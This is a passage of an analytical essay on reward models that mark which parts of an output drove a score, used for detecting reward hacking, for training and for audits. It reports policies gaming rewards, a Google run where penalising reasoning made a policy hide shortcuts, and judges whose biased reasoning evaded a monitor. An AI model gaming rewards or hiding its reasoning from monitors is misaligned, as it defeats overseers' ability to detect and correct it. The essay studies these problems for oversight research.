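To measure its accuracy they needed a label for each token, which they assigned as follows:

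1. Fixed rules searched each final answer for the three exploits and labelled the whole response as hacked or not.
2. In hacked responses, Claude Sonnet 5 marked the reasoning in which the model committed to an exploit, and further rules marked the exploit code. These tokens counted as hacking.
3. The researchers left out passages that only considered an exploit, any passages that Claude had marked in the other responses, and a margin around each hacking passage.
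4. All remaining tokens counted as non-hacking.

The test set of 553 responses had 76,296 hacking tokens and 827,627 others. The detector's AUROC was 0.995, so a random hacking token scores higher than a random other token 99.5% of the time. Its precision, the share of marked tokens that are actually hacking tokens, can be lower because non-hacking tokens are about 11 times as common. For example, a detector that found 90% of the hacking tokens and wrongly marked only 1% of the others would have a precision of 89%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report high precision at settings that recover most of the hacking tokens, but step 3 had removed many of the ambiguous tokens, which would have been the hardest to classify.

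They also flagged any response with at least 20 tokens scoring above 0.7. This rule flagged all 278 hacked responses and 14 of the 275 others, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 95%. These figures may be slightly inflated because the researchers had looked at some of the trained model's outputs before choosing the rule.

Ten of the 14 apparent false alarms contained passages that Claude had marked as exploit-related. In one, the model committed to the equality trick but stopped before writing an answer, so the rules had no code to check. In another, the answer did include a patch to the test report. These two look more like labelling errors than detector errors. However, in six of the 14 responses the model raised an exploit and then rejected or abandoned it, so a developer who penalised every alarm would have penalised the policy even when it decided not to cheat. In the four responses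 without marked passages, the model used the word "hack" for a crude shortcut, such as always returning −1.

Localization was useful here because the token scores showed which passages needed a second look. With an alarm but no token scores, someone would have had to read each response, and most are well over a thousand tokens long.

The detector covers only the kinds of hack its makers anticipated. None of the three exploits involves a stored answer, like the `return 365` in the dates example. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the detector to steer the model away from hacking as it wrote, a program at one setting still passed its recorded tests by returning prepared strings in the order of the tests. The detector also shows where a policy cheats, which isn't the same as showing what a reward model rewards. For example, it would have found nothing if the reward model had simply rewarded confident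 prose.

### Flaws that judges don't see

A judge can't mark a flaw it doesn't notice, and several judges may overlook the same one. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator with different reward models, and it produced structural defects with every one. These included warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

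The researchers then collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects, and checked which image each reward model scored higher.

| Reward model | Main purpose | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | 84 | 0 | 118 |
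| Grounding DINO | Whether the requested objects are present | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | Match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 |

The ties suggest that Grounding DINO and ORM mostly ignored the defects. HPS gave different scores to the two images but favoured the clean one barely more often than chance, so it was probably responding to something else, such as colour. Training with HPS and Grounding DINO together still produced defects. Comparing two reward models' scores won't reveal a defect that both miss.

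This blind spot depended partly on what developers had asked the models to judge. Hong and colleagues gave a general vision-language model a tuned prompt asking whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts, and used the probability of "no" as the score. The clean image scored higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. VIEScore2 learned from human marks on such defects, so it should also notice many of them. However, developers can train a judge to fix a blind spot only after someone has discovered it.

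Better judges also miss some flaws. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each, which might, for example, let a method see data it should not have access to. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. Models were asked to pick the sounder design in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were right both times in about 78% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

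The benchmark makes models look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers removed pairs that a group of models had found easy, and they estimate from human checks that about 14% of the remaining pairs lack a clear, consequential flaw. But a reward model usually scores one output at a time, and every model did worse when it rated each design separately from 0 to 100 than when it saw the two side by side. Opus 5 was still the best, but it rated the original higher only 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

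One judge noticed that the altered design leaked information, but counted it in the design's favour that the leak was "explicitly disclosed". Others treated an edit as sound because it was common practice or gave more detail. Ebadian and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when they told models that one design was flawed and named the general type of flaw. So some of these errors come from giving a flaw too little weight, and a checklist might reduce them.

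### Marking what earned the score

As with the goblins, a judge that marks only flaws would miss many of these hacks, because it is unlikely to mark features that it scores favorably or ignores.

When the reward model rewards the hack, marking the text that earned the score should reveal more. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, deleting the "feel free" closing from a medical answer would remove the 0.5 bonus, unless another rewarded phrase remained. That is a large loss on a scale where the researchers counted 0.99 as a high score. A developer who saw so much credit attached to a courtesy could suspect the reward model after reading one answer, without comparing training steps. Similarly, marking what the judge praised in the case of the disclosed leak would have led a reader straight to the planted flaw.

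Such marks help much less when the reward model ignores the defect. If a warped tennis racket doesn't affect the score, the marks would fall on the bright colours and leave the racket blank. They would still usefully show that colour was raising the score, but a person would have to find the racket by looking at the image. Neither kind of mark would do much to expose a preference for short answers. To detect that preference, a developer could plot scores against length or compare matched pairs, as Fein and colleagues did.

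None of these studies compared the two kinds of mark, so the advantage is plausible but untested. A good answer deserves credit almost everywhere, and a reviewer learns very little from a display that highlights most of the text. It would help to count how often each kind of content receives credit over the course of training. If credit for closing phrases appeared in 2% of answers early in training and 60% a hundred steps later, while credit for medical facts stayed level, the closing phrases would stand out.

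A developer also shouldn't rely on a judge's explanation of its own score, since judges whose scores were influenced by an invented date often gave other reasons. It would be safer to remove each sentence in turn and score the answer again. For an answer with 20 sentences this takes 20 extra scorings, which is too much computation for every output in a training run. But testing a few hundred answers from each stage of training would be enough to notice a rewarded phrase that had spread to a fifth of them.

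## What happens when a model is trained against localized judgments

A developer can use marks to train the policy as well as to inform people, giving each part of an output its own reward. The policy then learns more precisely what to change, but it is also rewarded for avoiding marks, which it can sometimes do without fixing any flaws.

### One reward for each part

A single score doesn't identify which part of an answer needs to change. Suppose a policy writes three sentences about the Eiffel Tower and gets the opening date wrong, and the answer scores 0.3 below the average for that question. In the simplest kind of training, every word of the answer then becomes less likely, including the correct ones. Localized judgments let the training algorithm treat the sentences differently.

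| Sentence | Reward from one score | Reward from marks |
|---|---|---|
| Work began in 1887. | −0.3 | +1 |
| It opened in 1899. | −0.3 | −1 |
| It is 330 metres tall. | −0.3 | 0 |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, use these three values. Every token in a passage the judge praises gets +1, every token in a passage it criticises gets −1, and the rest get 0. The basic training update is

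$$\sum_{t} \delta_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\delta_t$ is the reward for token $t$, and the gradient is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make that token more likely. A reward of −1 reverses the direction.

A mark also affects the tokens before it, because the algorithm gives each token a share of the rewards that come after it. With typical settings, the share shrinks by 5% per token. If the judge marked only "1899", and the year were a single token, the word "opened" two tokens earlier would still get −0.90. This discount also explains part of the benefit of localized marks. When the only reward comes at the end of an answer, a token 20 places earlier gets 36% of it, whereas a mark on that token counts in full, or 2.8 times as much.

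The researchers had GPT-4o write critiques and mark good and poor passages, then trained a small reward model to do the same. Policies trained on the reward model's marks consistently did better at summarising, coding and answering questions than policies trained on a single score. These gains didn't require very accurate marks. On code, 84% of the tokens that the reward model criticised matched the reference marks, but on question answering only 46% did, and it found 22% of the tokens criticised in the reference. Marking about 30% of the tokens gave a cleaner signal than marking 70%, because the extra marks fell on stylistic or irrelevant words.

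In one of the paper's examples, the critique is that a summary omits a writer's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. The passages marked as poor are two phrases that the summary does contain, "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Training makes those phrases less likely, but the rewards don't indicate what the policy should add.

### Rewards for regions of an image

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ImageDoctor*, applied the idea to image generators. Their judge draws boxes around possible flaws, reasons about them, and then produces four scores and heatmaps of the flaws. So unlike VIEScore2, it looks for flaws before it gives a score. The reward at position $(h, w)$ is

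$$R_D(h,w) = R + R_P(h,w)$$

where $R$ is the reward for the whole image and $R_P$ is based on the heatmaps. An image with a malformed hand might get 0.7 in the background and 0.3 at the hand. Training compares each position with the same position in other images that the policy generated for the same prompt.

Guo and colleagues report a 10% improvement over reward models that return a single score. Some of this probably comes from better scores, since ImageDoctor's scores have a correlation of 0.741 with human ratings, compared with 0.586 for the best earlier model. Using ImageDoctor's scores alone already improved training, and adding the heatmaps improved it further.

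Comparing the same position across images makes sense only if it shows the same thing in each. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose-to-Generate*, point out that a position may contain a hand in one image and background in another, because random changes early in the process move objects around. They therefore have all the images in a group share the early steps, which settle the layout, and add randomness only afterwards. A judge called ARGUS then draws boxes around defects such as malformed hands. Positions in or near a box lose reward, while a separate reward for overall quality still applies to the whole image. There is no penalty if ARGUS has low confidence in its diagnosis.

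| Images without defects | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| According to ARGUS | 62.2% | 85.6% |
| According to HumanRefiner, a separate detector | 42.2% | 74.8% |

The second row makes it unlikely that the generator merely learned which defects ARGUS overlooks. The first row alone could not rule this out, because ARGUS supplied the training reward. People in a blinded comparison also preferred the new images 82.5% of the time. These results are good evidence that training on marks can remove real defects. They are weaker evidence that locating the defects helps, because they compare the generator with its untrained version, not with one trained on a single score from ARGUS.

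A generator can also avoid defect marks on hands by not showing hands. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 800 test prompts that require the difficult subject or body part to be visible, and they count an image that hides it as a failure to follow the prompt. But they exclude those images when they calculate the share of defect-free images. Hiding more hands would not lower a generator's score on that measure, so a developer would have to check both the defect-free share and the rate of prompt-following failures.

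The judge needed similar precautions. ARGUS was rewarded for naming a type of defect only when its boxes overlapped enough with the human ones. Otherwise it could have learned to guess common defects without finding them. Li and colleagues also gave it extra images of normal hands and limbs, so that it wouldn't learn to mark every hand as defective.

### Steps that are correct but useless

With text, a policy can satisfy only the criterion it is marked on. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a passage. A process reward model scored each sentence of the reasoning 1 if the passage supported it and −1 if not.

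The researchers had good reason to reward the steps. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave answers supported by the passage 67.4% of the time on one dataset, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning were free of unsupported sentences. The researchers took cases where the answer was right despite such a sentence and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the false step. The model got 59.5% of these wrong. That figure overstates the danger, because the researchers kept the hardest of five questions for each case, but it suggests that false steps can cause errors on other questions.

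The trouble with this reward is that a sentence that repeats the passage is always supported by it. A policy could fill its reasoning with restatements, earn 1 for each of them, and get no closer to an answer. Nie and colleagues limited this in three ways:

- The policy gets rewards for individual sentences only if its final answer is right. If the answer is wrong, every token gets the reward for the answer.
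- An information gain penalty counters reward hacking. As the name suggests, support from the passage is no longer enough, and a sentence also has to add something.
- When the process reward model finds an unsupported sentence, the policy goes back to the point just before it and tries again. Training then compares the two continuations.

The third method compares the two attempts without scoring each sentence separately. If the original attempt earns 0 and the new one earns 1, the shared beginning effectively gets the average, 0.5. Relative to that average, the old ending gets −0.5 and the new ending gets +0.5. To the extent that these rewards depend on the final answer, restating the passage gains nothing unless it leads to a better answer.

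The table gives averages over five datasets for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy here is an F1 score against the reference answer.

| Training | Answers supported by the passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| Step scores averaged over the reasoning | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| Nie and colleagues' method | 79.8% | 62.3 |

In the second row, the policy improved on one measure and got worse on another. The last two rows suggest that keeping the step scores separate helps, although the methods also differ in other ways. The information gain penalty is another proxy, since a sentence can be new and supported by the passage but irrelevant to the question.

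### When a penalty reached the reasoning

Google has described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which pressure on a policy's written reasoning made its reward hacking harder to see. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

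During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the policy's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the policy took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see what this means for an overseer, suppose the policy took 100 shortcuts early in training and the number grew by the same 26%.

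| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Counting only the mentioned shortcuts would suggest that the policy had improved slightly, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts had quadrupled. Reading the reasoning would still have revealed most of the shortcuts, so it kept some value despite the penalty.

In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That makes the penalty the likely cause, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

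### Marks on reasoning and marks on answers

The lesson applies more to some marks than to others. A policy can stop mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning and still take it, because the marked sentence is only evidence of the shortcut. A wrong date in an answer, however, is itself the flaw. If "1899" is marked, the policy can avoid the mark by giving the right date or no date, and either change removes the false statement. Leaving the date out makes the answer less useful but doesn't deceive the reader.

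The danger returns if the judge recognises only some forms of a flaw. The policy may then hide a special case better instead of removing it, so that the judge no longer marks it, much as in Google's run. Whether the policy does this or learns to write working code depends on how well the judge recognises the flaw and how hard it is to solve the problem properly.

Process reward models are the closest parallel, because they often score the reasoning itself. Nie and colleagues' model penalizes written reasoning when it gives −1 to an unsupported sentence, so the policy could learn to leave out an unsupported thought that still shapes its answer. The large gain in accuracy suggests that the policy learned more than to omit such thoughts, but a developer couldn't treat its written reasoning as an independent check on how it reached its answer.

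Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it stays informative either. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rewarded only the final output, but with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the policy was given a word limit but rewarded for exceeding it. In another, it had to compare two answers that people liked equally, but was rewarded more for favouring Gemini's over Claude's. In the third, it was told to write correct code but rewarded for passing some tests and failing others. They trained three models this way, along with control versions on correct rewards.

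The models trained on the wrong rewards hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor read the task and the reasoning and judged whether the policy was pursuing a different goal. It flagged only 18% of the hacked outputs. On the first task, policies wrote up to three times as many words as the limit allowed, after reasoning mainly about how to stay within it.

The comparison task matters most here because the policy was itself a judge. Training had made it favour one company's model almost every time, but its reasoning seldom revealed this bias to the monitor. The monitor scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines catching hacks with avoiding false alarms. If a developer had published that judge's reasoning, overseers would have seen a respectable explanation for a decision that was in fact biased.

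The rewards in this study were unusually perverse, and the monitor never saw the outputs. Anyone who counted the words in the outputs would have caught the first hack immediately. The study therefore supports checking the output itself, which many localized judgments mark directly.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy was to put what the reward favours into words. They gave a language model high-reward and low-reward outputs from different stages of training and had it propose descriptions of the reward. They then put each description in the prompt of an untrained model and kept the one that raised that model's reward. Policies trained with this description in the prompt began to state it in their reasoning. One wrote that it should prefer the answer labelled as Gemini's whatever the content. The monitor's scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

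The selection step would also be useful without the training. If a description of what a reward model favours is right, a model that follows that description should score higher. A developer could use this to test patterns that seem to appear across thousands of marks, including those, such as length, that no single mark can show.

### What a training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied a simpler reward, a verifier that accepts or rejects each response. They assume that it accepts every correct response, but also some wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of responses that it accepts and $q$ is the share of those that are wrong, then the share of all responses that are correct is

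$$p_G = p(1-q)$$

Suppose training raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 80%, but the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. The reward rises by 30 points, while correct accepted responses fall from 45% to 40% of all responses. This can compound, because wrong responses influence each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses.

Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably detect from the training record alone that a verifier is accepting wrong responses, even if the record includes every prompt, response, verdict and update. Suppose all the accepted responses are correct in one case and half of them are wrong in another, but the verifier returns the same verdicts in both. The policy then receives the same updates and the records are identical, so an alarm based only on the record would go off equally often in both cases.

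The same reasoning applies to marks from the judge that supplies the reward, so storing more of them won't expose a flaw that the judge misses. But the proof assumes that no other information about correctness is available. A reviewer who reads the responses and knows something about the task adds such information, and marks might help that reviewer choose where to look.

Moya and colleagues audit some of the responses that a verifier accepts, checking whether they are really correct, and use the results to adjust training. This correction makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward. In an experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed that fall. The method assumes audits are always right, but human reviewers are often wrong, especially when they see a convincing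 explanation first.

### Training on marks or keeping them for audits

A developer who keeps marks out of training gives up some of the gains reported in Text2Grad and the image studies, but the marks stay more informative. If the policy was never rewarded for avoiding marks, fewer marks are better evidence that its outputs have improved. After training on the marks, the same drop could mean that the policy has learned which flaws the judge misses.

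None of these studies compared the two uses directly, but their results suggest that the choice should depend on what is marked. Training on marks is most attractive where the marked part is itself the flaw and someone can check the result independently, as with malformed hands. It is riskiest where the mark falls on evidence of misconduct, because the policy can remove the evidence and continue the misconduct.

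Marks can be only partly reserved for audits if they come from the same model as the score, because whatever that model misses will usually be absent from both. Marks that determine the score are tied to it most closely, but they are also the most exposed to gaming and can't be reserved for audits at all, because training on the reward means training against them.

Li and colleagues' evaluation offers a way around this, because they trained on one judge's marks and measured the result with another judge and with people. A developer could do the same throughout training by keeping a second judge and a random sample of human reviews out of the reward. The second judge would need different blind spots from the first. Choosing one with a different name or developer doesn't guarantee that, since Hong and colleagues found several reward models that all failed to penalise the same image defects.

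Audits also lose some independence when developers act on them. If reviewers find a rewarded closing phrase and the developer penalises it, the phrase becomes part of the training signal, and its disappearance is little evidence that the habit behind it has gone. Known faults are still worth fixing, but later audits then have to look for faults that earlier ones didn't target, which is easier if some reviewers read whole outputs without seeing any marks.

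## What a requirement could demand and how it could be checked

The weakest requirement would only make developers provide marks with every score to show which parts of the output drove it. Stricter versions would specify when the reward model records its evidence or how the score is calculated, or require the marks to pass a test.

### Possible rules

Under the weakest rule, a developer complies if each stored score has a mark beside it. A second model could add the marks with no change to the reward model. At the price Popov and colleagues reported for GPT-5.4, marking a million translations would cost only about $8,500, and people would have to annotate only a sample to check the marks' accuracy. Because the scores wouldn't change, scoring accuracy wouldn't suffer, but the marks wouldn't show anything about what the policy is learning.

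A stricter rule would require judges to record their evidence before scoring. The developer would keep the judge's notes and show that the scoring step received only those notes. Even then, a judge already biased toward a particular score could select quotations that support it.

Fixing the evidence first takes more computation because the steps have to run one after another. Tapwal and colleagues expect the overhead to be modest but didn't measure it. The overhead would be much larger for a reward model that normally returns only a number. With 300 tokens of notes per answer, scoring a million answers would mean generating 300 million tokens. Judges with locked evidence also declared more ties, and a policy learns nothing from two answers with equal scores. The extra ties would slow training if some were between answers that differ in quality.

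If the rule required developers to calculate scores from marks, they would publish the formula and anyone could recompute a score. Developers could most easily get around this by adding a mark called "overall impression" that covers the whole answer and can deduct any number of points. The formula would still be correct, but the score would again be unexplained. Banning such marks would leave no way to deduct points for a missing argument or a flattering tone. The evidence of lost accuracy is also clearest for this rule, since translation scores calculated from marks agreed less well with expert evaluations than overall ratings did. The rule would need better training data too, with a severity for every error, and professional error marking is expensive.

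A developer could instead have to publish the results of a faithfulness test for each version of a reward model. The test doesn't change the scores, so it doesn't make them less accurate, and testing a sample takes little computation. Most of the work is writing and checking the edits. A developer could still pass without helping anyone by marking half of every answer, or by testing on tidy benchmark answers instead of the policy's own outputs. The rule would therefore have to limit the size of marks and specify where the sample comes from.

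The narrowest rule would require marks only where a person reviews the judgment, such as when staff investigate a suspicious output. Marking a thousand reviewed outputs takes far less work than marking a million, and the training scores wouldn't change. But a developer could avoid the rule by reducing human review. The rule also wouldn't cover the ordinary training scores that nobody looks at, which is where the preference for goblins went unnoticed. The developer should test the display on its reviewers, starting with a version that shows the evidence before the verdict.

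### Asking another model whether the reasons are true

Checking explanations by hand is slow, so developers may want another model to do it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives a good reason not to ask that model only whether the stated reasons are correct.

The study used seven sets of rules for granting or denying requests, including those for US public housing and student aid. Because the rules are exact, a program can compute which changes would reverse a denial. Twenty language models wrote explanations of denials. In one case, a family had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. Gemma 4 12B's explanation mentioned only the assets. That reason was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be denied again.

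Three judge models rated a sample of explanations for denials that had several possible reasons. They separately rated whether the stated reasons were true and whether changing the cited facts would reverse the denial. The last two columns show how well each rating distinguished explanations that offered a way to reverse the denial from those that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for true reasons | Separation by "are the reasons true?" | Separation by "would acting on this work?" |
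|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Most explanations gave a true reason, so the high pass rates aren't alarming by themselves. But the judges' ratings also barely distinguished true reasons from false ones, with a separation of only 0.54 to 0.56, even though the judges were asked to make that distinction.

These explanations concern written rules, not reward scores, so the figures may not carry over. But the housing case has the same structure as a program with two serious bugs, where fixing one leaves the score unchanged. For a reward model, it would be better to ask whether fixing the marked passage would raise the score. A judge answering that question would have no written rules to consult, and when Gemma 4 31B explained denials without seeing the rules, the share of its explanations that offered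 a way to reverse the decision fell from 97% to 58%. It would be safer to fix the passage and run the reward model again, because that tests the effect on the score directly.

Arunkumar V also tried asking models for every rule that caused a denial. For the 14 open models that had done worst, this raised the share of explanations that offered a way to reverse the denial by 14 to 61 percentage points. But the smaller models then cited an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and for most of these models, a larger share of the facts was irrelevant. Requiring reward models to show every part of an output that affects its score would probably have the same drawback.

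### An audit of 300 judgments

Suppose an auditor draws 300 marked judgments at random from a training run. For each one, the auditor repairs the marked passage and has the reward model rescore the answer. The auditor also rewords nine unmarked passages of similar length, one at a time. A judgment passes if the repair changes the score more than any of the nine rewordings does.

The audit uses nine comparisons because a randomly placed mark would beat a single comparison half the time, but would beat all nine only about one time in ten. The audit needs 3,300 scorings, counting the originals, which is a tiny amount of computation for a company that trains large models. A language model could write the 3,000 edits it also needs, and people could check a sample.

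In this invented example, 12 judgments fail, a rate of 4% with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7%. The auditor can reasonably report that most of this reward model's marks passed this test on this policy's outputs. The audit wouldn't show that the reward model met a standard allowing at most 5% of judgments to fail, because the interval extends past 5%. At the same failure rate, the auditor would need about 1,800 judgments to bring the upper end down to 5%.

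The average can also hide a serious problem in one subject. If 30 of the 300 answers were about medicine and all 12 failures were among them, the failure rate for medical answers would be 40%. The sample is likely to miss rare hacks. If one output in a thousand contains a certain hack, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 contains no examples of it.

Passing also doesn't show that a reward model is accurate, since one that penalises hedging would pass easily if it marked the hedges. Some failures will have innocent explanations, as with the two bugs, so the auditor should read the 12 failed cases as well as count them.

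The test result also goes out of date. Training moves a policy towards outputs that score well, including those that do so by mistake, so a fault that affects 4% of judgments in March could affect far more by April. An auditor would have to repeat the test during training, preferably with extra samples from the highest-scoring outputs, rather than certify the reward model once.

### Who could impose a rule

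A laboratory could adopt any of these rules immediately, because it controls its reward models and keeps the training records. It could also quietly drop the rule if training slowed. A benchmark's makers could build reward models with known preferences, test whether each marking method reveals those preferences, and publicly rank the methods. That would encourage developers to improve their marks, but it wouldn't show how a private reward model behaves while a policy is being trained against it.

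An outside evaluator could find that out if the laboratory gave it access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access that independent evaluators should get under the EU code of practice for general-purpose models, including access to the model's activations, gradients and chains of thought. These all belong to the model under assessment, but to run the audit above, an evaluator would also have to send edited answers to the reward model used to train it.

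Regulators could make a rule binding, but the EU's main provisions on transparency and oversight are not aimed at reward models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13* of the AI Act, deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must be able to interpret its output. The system's instructions must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Under the Commission's text of *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the raters in the DeepMind experiments over-relied on the model despite repeated warnings. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article applies to some high-risk systems from December 2027 and to others from August 2028.

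Both articles could cover a judge model inside a product that screens job applications, but they normally wouldn't cover a reward model that a laboratory uses only to train another model. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts post-training, the stage in which developers use reward models, among these excluded activities.

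Apollo Research calls it an open question whether the Act covers systems that a company uses only internally, but makes a case that it generally does, except for systems built and used solely for scientific research. A reward model that a company runs for months to improve its products might count as an internal system, but Articles 13 and 14 would apply to it only if it were also high-risk.

The Act's documentation rules come closer to addressing reward models. *Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A sensible reading would include the reward model, but a general description would probably be enough. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's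 AI regulator, on request.

The voluntary code of practice adds some detail for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. In the code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories agree to report how they trained a model and whether they use it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so a company that used its flagship model as a judge would have to report that.

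Signatories also agree to describe how they scored their safety evaluations and to provide at least five random samples from each relevant one. If 4% of an evaluation's outputs had a problem, five samples would include a problematic one only 18% of the time, though the AI Office can ask for more samples. The chapter's glossary comes close to the idea of faithfulness, since its examples of sound evaluation practice include reasoning traces that are legible and represent the model's "inner workings". A later version could extend this example from reasoning to a judge's marks.

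None of these provisions requires a reward model used in training to show what drove its scores. A regulator who wanted that would need a new rule, or at least new guidance on what the documentation must contain.

### What else the effort could buy

Supporters of a requirement can cite Tapwal and colleagues, who hold that a decision is trustworthy only if its explanation reflects the evidence that drove it. Otherwise, somebody could use a label or a confident tone to steer an evaluation, and the explanation would not show it. Arunkumar V similarly argues that the explanation for a decision on benefits should come from the decision rule itself. For reward models, this supports calculating scores from marks, although a fixed formula explains only what happens after the judge has placed the marks.

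Opponents can also cite Arunkumar V, who acknowledges that giving every reason for an access denial can help an attacker probe the rules. A policy in training could similarly probe the reward model if the marks affect its reward. Developers could avoid much of this risk by showing the marks only to auditors.

The stronger objection is that the marks come from the same model whose mistakes they are meant to expose. Moya and colleagues tested how much independent information helps. They trained a small language model to replace a string of digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that had those two digits right but the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the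 results in training, 95.2% were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them.

Those audits, however, were always right and covered a quarter of accepted responses. At that rate, a training run with a million accepted responses would need 250,000 audits, far too many for people to do carefully. The experiment is good evidence for checking against something outside the reward model, but it doesn't show that a few hundred human reviews would be enough to correct training.

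A few hundred reviews could still help a developer discover a problem. The table compares four ways to use roughly the same amount of effort as the 300-judgment audit.

| Use of the effort | What it can find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion tests on marks | Marks that don't reflect the score | Rewarded features that nobody marked |
| Human reviews of random outputs, without marks | Faults that reviewers recognise, including omissions | Subtle faults, and the reason for a high score |
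| Controlled bias tests, which change one feature in many answers | Whether the reward model favours that feature | Features that nobody thought to test |
| Several judges for each output | Faults that at least one judge notices | Faults that all the judges overlook |

Extra judges are the easiest option to automate, but their value depends on how much the faults they miss overlap. If three judges each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 0.8% of faults will get past all three. If they all miss the same faults, 20% will still get past them. Developers shouldn't assume the 0.8% figure, because Hong and colleagues' image reward models shared blind spots.

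Controlled bias tests are probably the best place to start. A program can add a hedge, pad an answer or swap an author label in hundreds of cases, and the change in score is direct evidence of what the reward model rewards. These tests can detect a bias towards length, and they work even if the reward model returns only a number. The false labels, empty badges, padding and confident rewrites that Tapwal and colleagues used would make a reasonable first set.

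The weakness of testing for specific features is that somebody has to think of each feature first. Few people would have thought to test for goblins. Marking the parts of an output that raised its score could suggest features to test, even if many of the marks were unfaithful.
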